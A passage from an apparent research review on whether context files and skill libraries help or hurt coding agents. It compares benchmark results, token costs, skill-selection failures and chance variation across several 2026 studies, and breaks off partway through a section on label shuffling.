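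Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, scored 288 runs and found that context files had no clear effect on success. Codex averaged 32 tool calls per task with or without the project's guidance. But in one project, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This result comes from only a handful of tasks and could be chance, but it shows how an instruction could remove steps by giving the agent a fact it would otherwise have learned only by waiting for the tests to finish.

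### Cost per solved task

A single figure can combine success and expense. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the expected cost of one correct solution as

cost per solved task = C / R

where C is the average cost of an attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, an agent needs 1/R of them on average to get one success.

Suppose an agent starts with a 5,000-token prompt and makes ten calls, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. It reads 5,000 tokens before the first call, 6,000 before the second and 14,000 before the tenth, for a total of 95,000. A developer then adds a 1,000-token skill that leads to three more calls, and the agent still solves 60 tasks out of 100.

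| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per task | 10 | 13 |
| Tokens read per task | 95,000 | 156,000 |
| Tasks solved | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Tokens read per solved task | 158,000 | 260,000 |

Calls rise by 30%, but the tokens read per solved task rise by 64%, because the extra calls come at the end, when the conversation is longest, and the agent rereads the skill at every step. If cost is proportional to tokens read, the skill would have to raise the success rate from 60% to 98.5% to keep the cost per solved task unchanged. The real bill would usually rise by less, because many providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

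Using the results of Gloaguen and colleagues, the formula gives a cost per solved task for Sonnet of $1.57 without a file, $1.85 with the developers' file and $2.04 with a generated one. For GPT-5.2, the figures are $0.58, $0.79 and $0.84. Qwen's cost stays at about $0.28 with the developers' file because it solves enough extra tasks to offset the added expense. A team could reasonably keep the same kind of file for one model and drop it for another.

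### Public skills on programming tasks

Skills can have an even more erratic effect on token use. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first tested 49 public skills in March 2026, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 565 programming tasks. For 24 of the skills, the agent solved every task both with and without the skill, so the pass rate stayed at 100%, but it used more tokens with 16 of these skills and fewer with the other eight. A skill on monitoring networks of services raised its average from 133,000 to 733,000 tokens per task, while a skill on making Python programs resilient cut it from 529,000 to 119,000. Each skill had only 10 to 14 tasks, so some of this spread is probably noise.

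The current version of the benchmark is larger but includes no token figures. It tests 98 skills, with ten tasks each, in four configurations: Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, and both harnesses with Kimi-K2.6. Han and colleagues wrote each skill's tasks to suit that skill, which should favour the skills. The average *pass ratio*, the share of automatic checks that a run's output passes, was 76.59% without skills and 76.93% with them.

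The researchers detected no effect across the four configurations for 92 of the 98 skills. Of the other six, four helped and two did harm. With only ten tasks per skill, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, so the 92 skills aren't necessarily useless. Results from the smaller test often didn't hold in the larger one. For example, a skill for calculating financial risk gained 30 points in March but lost half a point in the larger test.

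The most harmful skill was asyncio-patterns, which covers Python's system for running several operations concurrently. It lowered the average pass ratio from 83.20% to 66.24%, with losses on eight of its ten tasks. The loss was between 16.1 and 18.6 points in all four configurations, whereas for most skills the effect in one configuration barely predicted the effect in another. The cause is therefore probably the skill's text, or a mismatch between that text and the checks, rather than a quirk of one model.

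Han and colleagues attribute the loss to "broad, poorly matched guidance" but don't trace it to a particular instruction. The skill could have led the agents to write worse concurrent code, or to write working code with a structure that the checks didn't accept.

They did trace the harm from another skill, github-actions-templates. One task asked for four workflow files in a `ci/` folder. The skill included a template for almost exactly this kind of file, but the template's first line placed it in `.github/workflows/`, where GitHub looks for workflows to run. Without the skill, Haiku put the files in the requested folder and passed all 16 checks. With it, Haiku used the template's location and failed 14 of them.

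The same error on two other tasks accounts for all 22.8 points that the skill lost with Haiku. In the other three configurations, the skill changed the pass ratio by at most 2.2 points. The error is another wrong argument value that satisfies the schema, and such errors may be fairly common. In 39 of the 118 comparisons where a skill lowered the pass ratio by at least 50 points, the checks found the agent's output missing or in the wrong place.

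### Matched skills and irrelevant skills of the same length

A long skill might do harm through its advice or simply because it lengthens the prompt. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, designed WebDev-Skills-Bench to separate these effects. They used 50 web projects, each with 20 tasks that build on one another, and matched 31 public skills to the projects they suited. This gave 117 pairings of a skill and a project. The agent had two attempts at each task, and the researchers ran each condition three times:

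- no skill
- the matched skill
- an irrelevant skill whose length in bytes was within 5% of the matched one's

Only the main skill file went into the prompt. Any scripts and reference documents went into the agent's workspace, so they didn't affect the comparison of lengths. The difference in pass rate between the irrelevant skill and no skill estimates the effect of adding a text of that length, and the difference between the matched and irrelevant skills estimates the effect of the content. The two differences add up to the total effect of the matched skill. In the table, every column after the token increase shows the percentage-point change in the share of tasks passed within two attempts.

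| Model | Tokens, matched skill | All tasks | Easy tasks | Due to length | Due to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +72% | −4.2 | −5.3 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | +74% | −1.3 | −4.0 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | +91% | −2.3 | −10.7 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +394% | −2.0 | −7.3 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

All four models used far more tokens and solved slightly fewer tasks. Yang and Fan caution that DeepSeek's increase is inflated because some of its runs without a skill failed early and used few tokens. The increases also include the skill's own text, so they don't show how many extra calls the agent made. Token counts for the irrelevant skills would help separate the skill's text from the extra calls, but the published figures cover only the matched skills.

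An irrelevant skill caused most or all of the damage that the matched skill caused for Sonnet and Qwen, so shortening the skill might help these models more than rewriting its advice. The irrelevant skill barely affected GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, so Yang and Fan conclude that the matched skill's content misled those two models. The evidence for this is weaker, because the content effects are only 1.1 and 1.4 points, while Sonnet's overall score varied by about four points between repeated runs of the same condition.

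The control also measures more than length, because an irrelevant skill still contains instructions, and some of them may mislead the agent. Neutral text of the same length would test the effect of length more cleanly. The control does show that a loss with a relevant skill isn't enough to blame the skill's advice, since for some models an irrelevant skill would have done as much harm.

The losses on easy tasks were statistically reliable for all four models. Results on harder tasks were mixed, and DeepSeek gained 11.7 points on moderately difficult ones. But far fewer runs reached the harder tasks, because the easy tasks come early in each project and a run ends when the agent fails a task twice. Qwen had too few such runs to report. The evidence that skills hurt on easy tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they don't hurt on harder ones.

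One of Sonnet's runs suggests how a skill can make an agent fail an easy task. The agent had to build a form titled "Create Blog", and it first gave the submit button the same text. The test searched the page for that text, found it twice and failed. This happened with and without the skill. On the second attempt without the skill, the agent renamed the button "Submit" and went on to task 11. With the skill, which advised repeating the operation's name in a button's label, it chose "Create Blog Post". That label still contains "Create Blog", so the test failed again and the run ended at task 4. Yang and Fan call this *retry lock-in*, because the skill held constant a choice that the agent would otherwise have varied. The failure also depended on how the test located the form's title, since a human user would have had no trouble with either label.

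The skill helped in 17% to 36% of pairings, depending on the model. Yang and Fan took five of the helpful pairings and removed one kind of content at a time. Removing the code examples cut about 34,500 input tokens per run and hardly changed success on average, but the examples helped DeepSeek by 8.3 points and hurt Sonnet by 15.3. Deleting them would therefore save money with Sonnet but lower DeepSeek's success rate.

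### Extra calls and crashed runs in production skills

Skills can do much better when they supply knowledge the agent lacks. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA compared 947 pairs of runs with and without a skill. The pairs covered four agent harnesses and 58 production skills from company repositories and public catalogues. The average score was 0.53 without the skill and 0.75 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The run with the skill scored higher in 689 pairs, the same in 171 and lower in 87.

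The score is an average of six measures, and some of them reward the agent for using the skill. One checks whether the agent read the expected skill file, which it can't do when the file is absent. A run with a worse answer can therefore get a higher score, so more than 87 answers may have been worse. The two measures of the outcome alone rose by 0.18 on average. The benefit is real on this evidence, but language models graded those outcomes, and the researchers haven't checked the grades against human judgments.

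Another of the six measures, which covers unnecessary work, combines the share of tool calls that were productive with a check that the agent read only the skills it was supposed to read. It counts signs of waste such as repeatedly opening a program's help text, listing the wrong folders or installing packages during the task. Like call precision, it can penalise useful exploration. It rose by 0.28 on average with skills but improved in only 41.7% of pairs.

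The records of the negative results show two different problems. In some, the agent found the skill but then made extra tool calls that didn't improve its answer, skipped a check, or gave a truncated reply. In others, the run itself failed. One set of runs with a skill produced no scores, while the runs without it finished. A crash like this could come from the test infrastructure and is not evidence against the skill's advice.

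Kevin and colleagues don't say how many negative results belong to each kind. The 947 pairs include only cases with a score in both conditions, so a run that crashed before grading shouldn't be among the 87. In a later check of the records, 40 cases had a score only without the skill and 33 only with it. Counting the 40 as failures of the skill lowered the average gain from 0.215 to 0.184. Missing runs therefore don't account for the average gain, but a few crashed runs could easily make a single skill look harmful.

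Adding skills to a library can slow an agent well before it makes the agent less successful. A separate test varied how many skills the agent could see. As the number rose from one to 20, the average gain stayed between 0.13 and 0.15, but the average running time rose from 258 to 451 seconds. With 50 skills, the average running time reached 1,290 seconds, and the pass rate with the target skill fell from 72.5% to 55%.

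### When an extra check is worth its price

A developer might reply that a coding agent *should* run more tests, because a mistake in working software can cost far more than a few cents of computing. Cost per solved task leaves this out. It treats a failure as a wasted attempt, when a failed attempt may also delete data or take an engineer an hour to repair. If a failure costs L beyond the attempt itself, the added work pays for itself when

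ΔC < ΔR × L

where ΔC is the added cost per task and ΔR is the rise in the success rate. In the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, the developers' files added about 8.5 cents per task on average. If their 2.4-point gain is real, the files are worth having whenever a failure costs more than about $3.60, which is a few minutes of an engineer's time. If the true gain is zero, they never pay for themselves on this measure. The experiment was too small to distinguish these possibilities. Khatri estimates that detecting even a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks with three runs each.

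Han and colleagues found one case where additional steps clearly helped. A skill for the testing tool Vitest told the agent to install the project's software and run its tests. Without the skill, GPT-5.4-mini installed the necessary tools on only four of the ten tasks and submitted untested code on the rest. With it, the agent ran the tests successfully on all ten, and its pass ratio rose by 41 points. In the other three configurations, the agents already installed the tools on nine or ten tasks, and the skill had no reliable effect. An instruction to check helps most when an agent would not otherwise check, and *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* found that most agents already check.

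A researcher could test whether a checking instruction is worth the extra steps by removing only that instruction, as Gloaguen and colleagues did with the section on testing, and running enough tasks to detect a small change in success. The researcher should also record how often a check found an error that the agent then corrected. A test that passes on code the agent never changes again adds steps but can't have improved the result, although it may give the user some justified confidence in it.

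Pass rates may miss some of the benefit of added instructions. A file that makes an agent follow the project's style, or check a folder before deleting it, could save a reviewer's time or prevent a rare accident without changing them. Measuring this would require counts of review corrections and harmful actions, which none of these studies provides. It would also help to give the agent without the instruction the same budget, for instance by letting it retry failed tasks once. If retrying solves more tasks than the added checks do, the money is better spent on retries, at least where a failed first attempt does no damage.

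## Skills picked from a library that do not fit the task or its tools

Kevin and colleagues found that a larger skill library can lower an agent's pass rate even when the library still contains the skill the task needs. The agent may open the wrong skill or none at all, or it may open the right one but lack a tool that the skill requires. The added text may also distract the agent, regardless of its content.

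### Competing skills and a longer prompt

*More Skills, Worse Agents?* (Song and Wei, 2026) splits the performance loss from a growing library into two parts. *Skill shadowing* is the loss that occurs when the agent picks a skill with a similar description instead of the helpful one, much as a variable in a program can hide another with the same name. *Context overhead* is the remaining loss, which occurs when the agent chooses the same skills as before but works less well with a longer prompt.

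They used SkillsBench, a set of 88 tasks in areas such as finance and scientific computing, each with its own skills. They kept 38 combinations of task and model in which each of the task's skills had raised the pass rate by at least four points. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did the tasks with only the helpful skills, and again with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills.

In each run the agent opened only helpful skills (o), at least one other skill (m), or none (n). Let π be the share of runs in a group and ρ the pass rate within it, with a star for the small library of helpful skills. The two parts are then

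context overhead = πₙ\*(ρₙ\* − ρₙ) + πₒ\*(ρₒ\* − ρₒ)

skill shadowing = (πₙ\* − πₙ)ρₙ + (πₒ\* − πₒ)ρₒ − πₘρₘ

The upper line keeps the agent's choices as they were with the small library and changes only the pass rates. The lower line keeps the pass rates of the large library and changes only the choices. Together they add up to the whole drop. With the published figures for 202 skills, they give

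context overhead = 0.12 × (0.12 − 0.07) + 0.88 × (0.52 − 0.45) ≈ 0.07

skill shadowing = (0.12 − 0.385) × 0.07 + (0.88 − 0.526) × 0.45 − 0.089 × 0.09 ≈ 0.13

The second result is slightly below the published 0.14 because the inputs are rounded. The table gives the published estimates in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Skills in the library | Context overhead | Skill shadowing | Total drop |
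|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 6 (−11 to 22) | 3 (−1 to 7) | 8 (2 to 15) |
| 102 | 6 (−11 to 23) | 8 (2 to 15) | 14 (9 to 19) |
| 202 | 7 (−13 to 25) | 14 (6 to 26) | 21 (15 to 27) |

The paper's headline figure of "21%" is a drop of 21 points, from a pass rate of roughly 47% to 27%. Song and Wei conclude that shadowing is the main bottleneck and that context overhead is indistinguishable from zero. But the interval for context overhead runs from −13 to 25 points, which is too wide to show whether the effect is small. At 52 skills, the estimate for context overhead is twice that for shadowing. For Sonnet at 202 skills, context overhead makes up 11 of the 15 points lost, again with a very wide interval.

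The groups also contain different tasks, so the split is less clean than the formulas suggest. With 52 or 102 skills, Sonnet passed every run in which it opened no skill, presumably because it skipped skills only on tasks it could do anyway. With 202 skills, Haiku passed only 3% of the runs in which it opened none. If a longer list leads an agent to skip skills mainly on hard tasks, the runs where it still opens them will be easier than before, and the estimate of context overhead will be too low.

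### Opening no skill at all

The agents more often opened no skill than the wrong one, although the term "shadowing" suggests wrong picks. As the library grew to 202 skills, the share of runs in which Haiku opened no skill rose from 19.1% to 65.9%, and it opened an unhelpful skill in only 4.8%. Sonnet kept opening skills, and 14.0% of its runs included an unhelpful one.

The clearest wrong pick came in a task to count coins in a Mario video. In all 26 runs, the agents opened a skill called video-frame-extraction, whose description was closer to the request than the descriptions of the task's own skills were. With 202 skills, they opened an unhelpful skill in only about 44 of 494 runs, so this one task may account for most of the wrong picks. However, the paper's counts for individual mix-ups don't agree with that total.

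Other experiments found the same pattern. In *Skill-Use*, with libraries of up to 30 skills, most failures were runs in which the model opened no skill. It rarely picked the wrong one, and when it did, it mainly confused skills with broad descriptions, such as test-driven-development and software-architecture. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills to the library cut the share of needed skills that agents opened from 73.6% to 27.4%. When the same models only had to choose skills from that library, they picked 73.9% of the needed ones, so they could recognise the right skills but mostly failed to open them while working on the task.

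Song and Wei's formula attributes every unopened skill to shadowing, even if the agent overlooked it only because the list was long. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, masking only the irrelevant descriptions raised the share of needed skills that the agent opened from 18.3% to 63.3% without shortening the list, which suggests that the attribution is mostly fair.

Unneeded skills hurt performance more when they resemble the skills a task needs. In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) added 50 distractors to the needed skills and scored the models' choices from 0 to 1, deducting for both missed and surplus skills. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 with unrelated distractors and 0.59 with very similar ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.87 and 0.71. On complete tasks, just five distractors, three of them similar, lowered Opus's success rate from 88% to 80% and Kimi K2.6's from 66% to 54%.

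The library size at which selection breaks down varies. A test that *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) summarises found 96–98% accuracy with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Zhu and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash's choices began to get worse at about 26 distractors and Opus's at about 194.

These losses do not necessarily mean that agents did worse than they would have with no skills. Song and Wei compared the large library with a small one that held only helpful skills, so their drop may be only a lost benefit. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, agents solved 51.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts when given only the needed skills. Adding 1,000 irrelevant skills lowered this to 38.6%, which was still above the roughly 29% they solved with no skills.

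A wrong pick doesn't always ruin the work. Jiang and colleagues found that related skills can still provide useful procedures, and that picking the correct skill doesn't guarantee success. In Song and Wei's 102-skill library, when the agent opened only unhelpful skills, 10% of runs fully passed, but the runs passed 80% of the individual checks.

### Recommending a few skills instead of showing them all

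If models choose skills well when that is their only job, a harness can make selection a separate step. In *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one agent searches the library before the work begins. It reads the full text of promising skills, checks that they suit the task's environment, and passes on a small set with a short guide to using them. The agent that does the task sees only that set.

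The tests covered the 30 hard tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, with five runs per task. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with using no skills, totaled separately for tasks that improved and tasks that got worse.

| Library | Whole library visible | Recommended skills only |
|---|---|---|
| Built up during the test | +3.3 −6.7 | +6.0 −6.0 |
| Built beforehand and frozen | +11.3 −3.3 | +15.3 −2.0 |

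Liu and colleagues present these results as evidence that recommendation controls harmful exposure to skills. Each condition had 150 runs. In the upper row, the agents gained 5 passes and lost 10 with the whole library, and gained 9 and lost 9 with recommendations. The net loss disappeared mainly because the agents gained four more passes, while they lost only one fewer. With the frozen library, losses fell from five runs to three. Recommendation helped on balance, but these results are weak evidence that it prevents harm.

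The reduction in token use is much clearer. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, first letting a model pick up to five skills cut average token use per run with 1,000 irrelevant skills from 1.97 million to 547,000. It also raised the share of tasks that GLM-5 solved within three attempts from 42.7% to 58.5%.

A recommender can't make a poor skill library useful. When Liu and colleagues recommended skills from a collection of 10,000 public skills, GPT-5.5's score on the hard Terminal-Bench tasks fell from 72.1% to 62.1%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, the same collection lowered GPT-5.2's score by 3.4 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.3 points. The recommended skills presumably looked relevant, but a skill can be relevant to a task and still be unsuitable for it.

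### Skills that conflict with the task, the tools or each other

In the SkillAligner experiments, Li and colleagues inserted the five best-matching skills into the prompt, so the agent did not have to select them. They sorted the resulting regressions into three kinds of mismatch. The examples in the table come from WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent can only search and click.

| Mismatch between | What goes wrong | Example | Share of regressions |
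|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and task | The skill ignores the task's goal or one of its constraints | A skill shortens the search phrase and drops the type of product | 38.6% |
| Skill and environment | The skill needs a tool, action or resource that the agent lacks | A skill calls for a selector script that the agent has no way to run | 26.7% |
| Skill and skill | The instructions of two skills work against each other | One skill returns to the results after a rejected product, and another picks the same product again | 28.6% |

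The other 6.2% had no clear cause. GPT-5.5 assigned the categories after comparing the records of the successful and failed runs. Its prompt described each case as a regression caused by the skills, which may have biased it toward finding a mismatch even where the agent had only made a mistake.

In one WebShop task, the user wanted a "sound column" subwoofer with Bluetooth for under $660. Without skills, Qwen3-32B searched for the full phrase and bought a suitable product in three actions. With skills, it followed advice to search with only a few distinguishing words, left out "sound column", and bought an ordinary soundbar. Every call it made was valid. The skill with the unavailable selector script was also in the prompt, but the shortened search caused the failure.

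Overall, the inserted skills caused regressions on 10.3% of tasks for Qwen3-8B, 11.3% for Qwen3-32B and 11.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are shares of all tasks, including those the models failed without skills. Nearly 99% of the tasks were search questions. Gemini answered 36.5% of those correctly without skills, and adding skills made it fail almost a third of the ones it had answered correctly (11.5% of all search questions). Qwen3-8B lost about 44% of its correct answers. In Tank and Nama's office tasks, skills made agents fail about 11% of the tasks they could already do.

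### Adapting skills before the agent starts

SkillAligner treats the retrieved skills as drafts. Before the task begins, a single call to the model receives the task, the five skills and a specification of the available tools and action formats. It then does three things:

1. It lists the task's goal and hard constraints, breaks the skills into fragments, and drops or shortens those that don't serve the task.
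2. It checks the remaining steps against the tools. It rewrites a step if an equivalent action exists, makes it conditional if its usefulness depends on what the agent finds later, and discards it if neither is possible.
3. It puts the steps in order, merges duplicates and resolves conflicts.

The result is a short guide with a main route, checks, things to avoid and fallbacks, which the agent sees instead of the skills. For the subwoofer, the guide marked "sound column" as a phrase to keep and removed the call to the missing script, and the agent bought the right product.

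| Text given to the agent | Average success across models and benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9% |
| The five skills unchanged | 47.1% |
| A guide written without seeing any skills | 46.0% |
| A guide adapted from the five skills | 58.2% |

In the third row, the control, a plan written from only the task and the tool specification did almost as well as five skills in their original form. But the skills did contain useful knowledge, because a guide that drew on them scored 12.2 points higher than one that didn't.

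Adaptation also cut regressions. On search questions, they fell from 10.3% to 3.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 11.5% to 2.3% for Gemini. Random variation also affected runs with the guide, so it probably explains only a small part of the regressions with unchanged skills.

The extra call added about 8% to token use, but shorter runs and prompts made the total 38% lower than with unchanged skills. Varying the library size between 200 and 2,000 skills made no consistent difference, which makes sense because only five skills ever reached the adapter.

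The guide is fixed before the agent has seen anything, so it can't correct a mismatch that appears partway through the task. The benchmarks score only the outcome, so they don't measure how many calls to missing tools the adaptation prevented.

### Skills that the agent searches for itself

Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, measured whether agents benefit on the particular tasks where they look up a skill. They gave 17 models short Python problems from a benchmark called MBPP+ and a tool for searching a library of nine coding skills. Each search added the full text of the three best matches to the prompt, and the model could search up to three times. It also did every task without the search tool. Their measure, the *Retrieval-Invoked Actual-Use Effect* (RAE), is

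RAE = (b − c) / n

where n is the number of tasks on which a search returned a skill, b the number of gains among them and c the number of regressions. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 8 gains and 45 regressions on 233 such tasks, so its RAE was (8 − 45)/233, or −15.9 points.

RAE corrects a misleading comparison between tasks where the model used a skill and tasks where it didn't. In one set of 80 tasks, DeepSeek did 46.2 points better on those with a retrieved skill, but its RAE was −23.1. The apparent advantage came from comparing a group of 78 tasks with a group of two.

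The effect varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5's RAE stayed between 0 and +2.7 points on four sets of coding tasks. Qwen3-235B's reached +15.5 on one of those sets. The RAE of Mistral's 24B model fell as low as −45.5.

Cho and Park replaced the skills with other text for two models with large losses, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table also gives the change over all tasks, including those where the model retrieved nothing.

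| What the search returned | DeepSeek, RAE | DeepSeek, all tasks | Gemini, RAE | Gemini, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real skills | −15.9 | −15.8 | −17.9 | −17.9 |
| Random, irrelevant skills | −15.1 | −15.4 | −15.4 | −17.9 |
| Uninformative filler | −10.2 | −10.8 | −5.0 | −7.1 |
| Skills with deliberate errors | −9.1 | −9.6 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Nothing usable | none | −10.0 | none | −15.4 |

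Much of the damage seems to come from having or using a search tool, not from the skills. In the bottom row, DeepSeek lost 10.0 points and Gemini 15.4 even though the search gave them no skill text. This contradicts the impression from the RAE columns that almost any added text does harm and that its content matters little.

The top row is also hard to compare with the others, because it covers three sets of 80 tasks while the controls used a single set three times. On shared tasks, DeepSeek scored 0 to 4.1 points higher with real skills than with filler. Gemini scored 3.8 to 14.0 points lower, but only one of its three differences was clearly nonzero.

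Returning more skills per search didn't reliably do more harm. DeepSeek's RAE was −24.7 when each search returned one skill and −9.1 when it returned three or five. Gemini's stayed between −11.4 and −15.6.

### Retrieved and then ignored

GPT-5.5 classified the 85 regressions that these two models had with real skills. In 58 of them, the answer showed no sign that the model had used the retrieved text. The model misapplied a skill in eight, used one sensibly but still failed in ten, and broke the output format in eight, for example by leaving traces of the tool call in its answer. The remaining case was unclear.

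Nine people then relabelled 50 of the cases. A majority agreed on one of the five labels in 42 cases, and that label matched GPT-5.5's in only 22 of them. Agreement was much higher on whether the model had used the skill at all (41 of 49), so the broad finding is more reliable than the detailed categories.

Gemini showed no clear use of the skill in 31 of its 40 regressions (78%), but the share was also 78% across all its runs with a retrieved skill. For DeepSeek, it was 69% of regressions and 55% of all such runs. These figures don't establish that ignoring a skill caused the failures. An ignored skill could have distracted the model without leaving a visible trace, but losses also occurred when the search returned nothing, so the search itself is at least as likely a cause.

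### Can counting only the searched tasks bias the result?

RAE compares each task with itself, so it doesn't matter whether the model tends to search on easy or hard tasks. But the model decides during the run whether to search, and that decision may reflect how the run is going.

Suppose a model solves a task in 80% of its runs and the skills have no effect. In half of the runs it starts confused, searches for help and succeeds 60% of the time. In the other half it doesn't search and always succeeds. RAE would show a loss of 20 points, because it compares the 60% with the 80% that the model achieves without the tool. The runs without a search would show a gain of 20 points, so the average over all runs would correctly be zero.

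Cho and Park acknowledge that the model selects these tasks itself and that RAE is not an unbiased causal effect. The all-tasks columns provide a check because they include every task. If selection had caused the losses, they should be smaller or absent in those columns, but they are just as large. DeepSeek also retrieved something on 97% of tasks, which left little room for selection.

Gemini retrieved skills on 196 of 240 tasks, with a net loss of 35 (18%). Its net loss over all tasks was 43, so it also lost a net 8 (18%) on the 44 tasks where it retrieved nothing and the prompt contained no skill text. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B never retrieved a skill, yet its accuracy was 65.8 points lower with the search tool than without it. Selection bias is a weakness of RAE, but the larger problem here is that the baseline run lacks the search tool as well as the skills, so RAE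 can't separate the effect of the skill text from that of the tool.

### Does added text do harm whatever it says?

The experiments seem to disagree about this partly because they added different things and held different things fixed.

| Experiment | What it added | What it held fixed | Tasks and models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Wei | Names and descriptions, for a total of 202 skills | The mix of choices the agent made | Long tasks, two Claude models | −7 points, but anywhere from −25 to +13 |
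| Yang and Fan | The full text of an irrelevant skill | The length of the text | Web projects, four models | −0.2 to −3.5 points |
| Cho and Park | A search tool and filler text | The task | Short Python problems, two models | −10.2 and −5.0 points |

The largest losses come from the experiment that changed the most things at once. Its controls allow a fairer comparison because filler text and empty results were tested on the same 80 tasks. Over all tasks, DeepSeek lost 10.8 points with filler and 10.0 with empty results, so the meaningless text did almost no additional harm. Gemini lost 7.1 points with filler and 15.4 with empty results, so it did better with the filler.

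Irrelevant text that looks like real advice can do more harm than filler. On those same tasks, random skills lowered DeepSeek's score by 4.6 points more than filler did, and Gemini's by 10.8 points more. This fits the masking test and the signs that descriptions alone can change an agent's answers. DeepSeek's result with corrupted skills doesn't fit, because those skills lowered its score slightly less than filler did.

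On this evidence, plausible but irrelevant instructions are a bigger risk than prompt length, at least for prompts of this size. The evidence on length is still limited, and Yang and Fan's results suggest that some models are more sensitive to it than others. A better test would give the agent the same search tool in both runs and decide at random whether a search returns a skill or filler of equal length, much as per-task masking does with the skills in a library.

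## How many measured losses are chance

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next when nothing has changed. Any comparison of single runs, including the one in which Tank and Nama counted 324 regressions, therefore contains some losses that the skills did not cause. A reanalysis of SkillsBench, the benchmark on which Song and Wei based their test of large libraries, found no task on which skills did statistically significant harm, although it could have missed fairly large losses. But an experiment with skills that models had rewritten many times found a loss that appeared in every repetition.

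### How two identical runs diverge

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running agents without skills on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It tested 12 combinations of model, harness and sampling temperature, ten times each. Within each combination, the best and worst pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but 15.5% in all five, so it solved about 37% in some attempts but not others.

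Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next token every time, did not remove the variation. Servers process requests in changing batches, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. In one pair of zero-temperature runs, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a change to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. In one run, it then wrote that it would "search for" the class, looked in a single file, and later put its patch in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote that it would "check" the source code, searched the whole folder, and solved the task.

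Adding a skill changes the prompt, so it can change an agent's actions from the first few tokens even if the skill's advice is irrelevant to the task. These chance differences should produce about as many gains as losses over many tasks, but on a single task they can't be distinguished from help or harm caused by the advice.

### SkillsBench and its 13 losing tasks

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 87 tasks from fields such as seismology, finance and cybersecurity, each with skills that people wrote or selected. The agent works in a container, an isolated computer system with the task's data, and automatic tests check the files it produces. The tasks are much broader than function calls, and a run can include many tool calls. The score reflects only the final result, so it can't show whether a skill led to extra or malformed calls.

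The published results cover 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness. Each configuration ran every task three times with skills and three times without. Skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every configuration improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. But on 13 of the 87 tasks, the agents did worse on average with skills.

Each task had 54 runs per condition (18 configurations with 3 runs each), so one run changes the task's pass rate by about 1.9 points. The table shows some of the published losses as numbers of runs.

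| Task | Change in points | Fewer passes in 54 runs | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling exams | −7.4 | 4 | The skill displaced a better approach |
| Writing a network-security rule | −7.4 | 4 | The skill required a tool the agent couldn't debug |
| Adaptive cruise control | −5.6 | 3 | The skill's method was too heavy |
| Repairing a flaw in an Erlang server | −3.7 | 2 | The skill required a tool the agent couldn't debug |
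| Translating Python to Scala | −1.9 | 1 | The skill displaced a better approach |

No task lost more than four passes. Li and colleagues found the proposed causes by comparing records of runs with and without skills. These causes are plausible, but a failed run and a successful one nearly always differ in some way, and a handful of runs can't show that the difference caused the failure.

### Cells that could not show a loss

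Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 7,554 public SkillsBench runs from 28 configurations and 83 tasks, including configurations that the published results leave out. The average gain with skills was 18.7 points, but 17 tasks showed a net loss. They grouped the runs into 1,421 *cells*, each containing one configuration's runs on one task, with at most three runs per condition. In 219 cells, at least one condition had only a single run.

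| Average score without skills | Cells | Loss with skills | No change | Gain with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 823 | 0 | 458 | 365 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 339 | 103 | 54 | 182 |
| 1 | 259 | 66 | 193 | 0 |
| All | 1,421 | 169 | 705 | 547 |

In 823 cells, or 58%, the agent failed every run without skills, so no skill could have lowered its score. The 169 losses make up 12% of all cells but 28% of the 598 where a loss was possible. The 28% figure is more relevant to a developer whose agent already does its job fairly well.

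The same arithmetic can make skills look more harmful to stronger models. A stronger model passes more tasks without skills, so more of its results can get worse and fewer can improve. Zhang and Long analysed two batches of runs. Agents without skills scored higher in the later batch than in the earlier one, and losses occurred in 12.8% of cells, up from 10.0%. This increase could occur even if skills misled the stronger models no more often.

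### Shuffling the labels

To find out how many losses chance alone would produce, Zhang and Long shuffled the labels "with skills" and "without skills" among the runs in each cell. Each run keeps its score, but its label no longer depends on whether the agent had skills, so any difference between the two groups after shuffling is due to chance.

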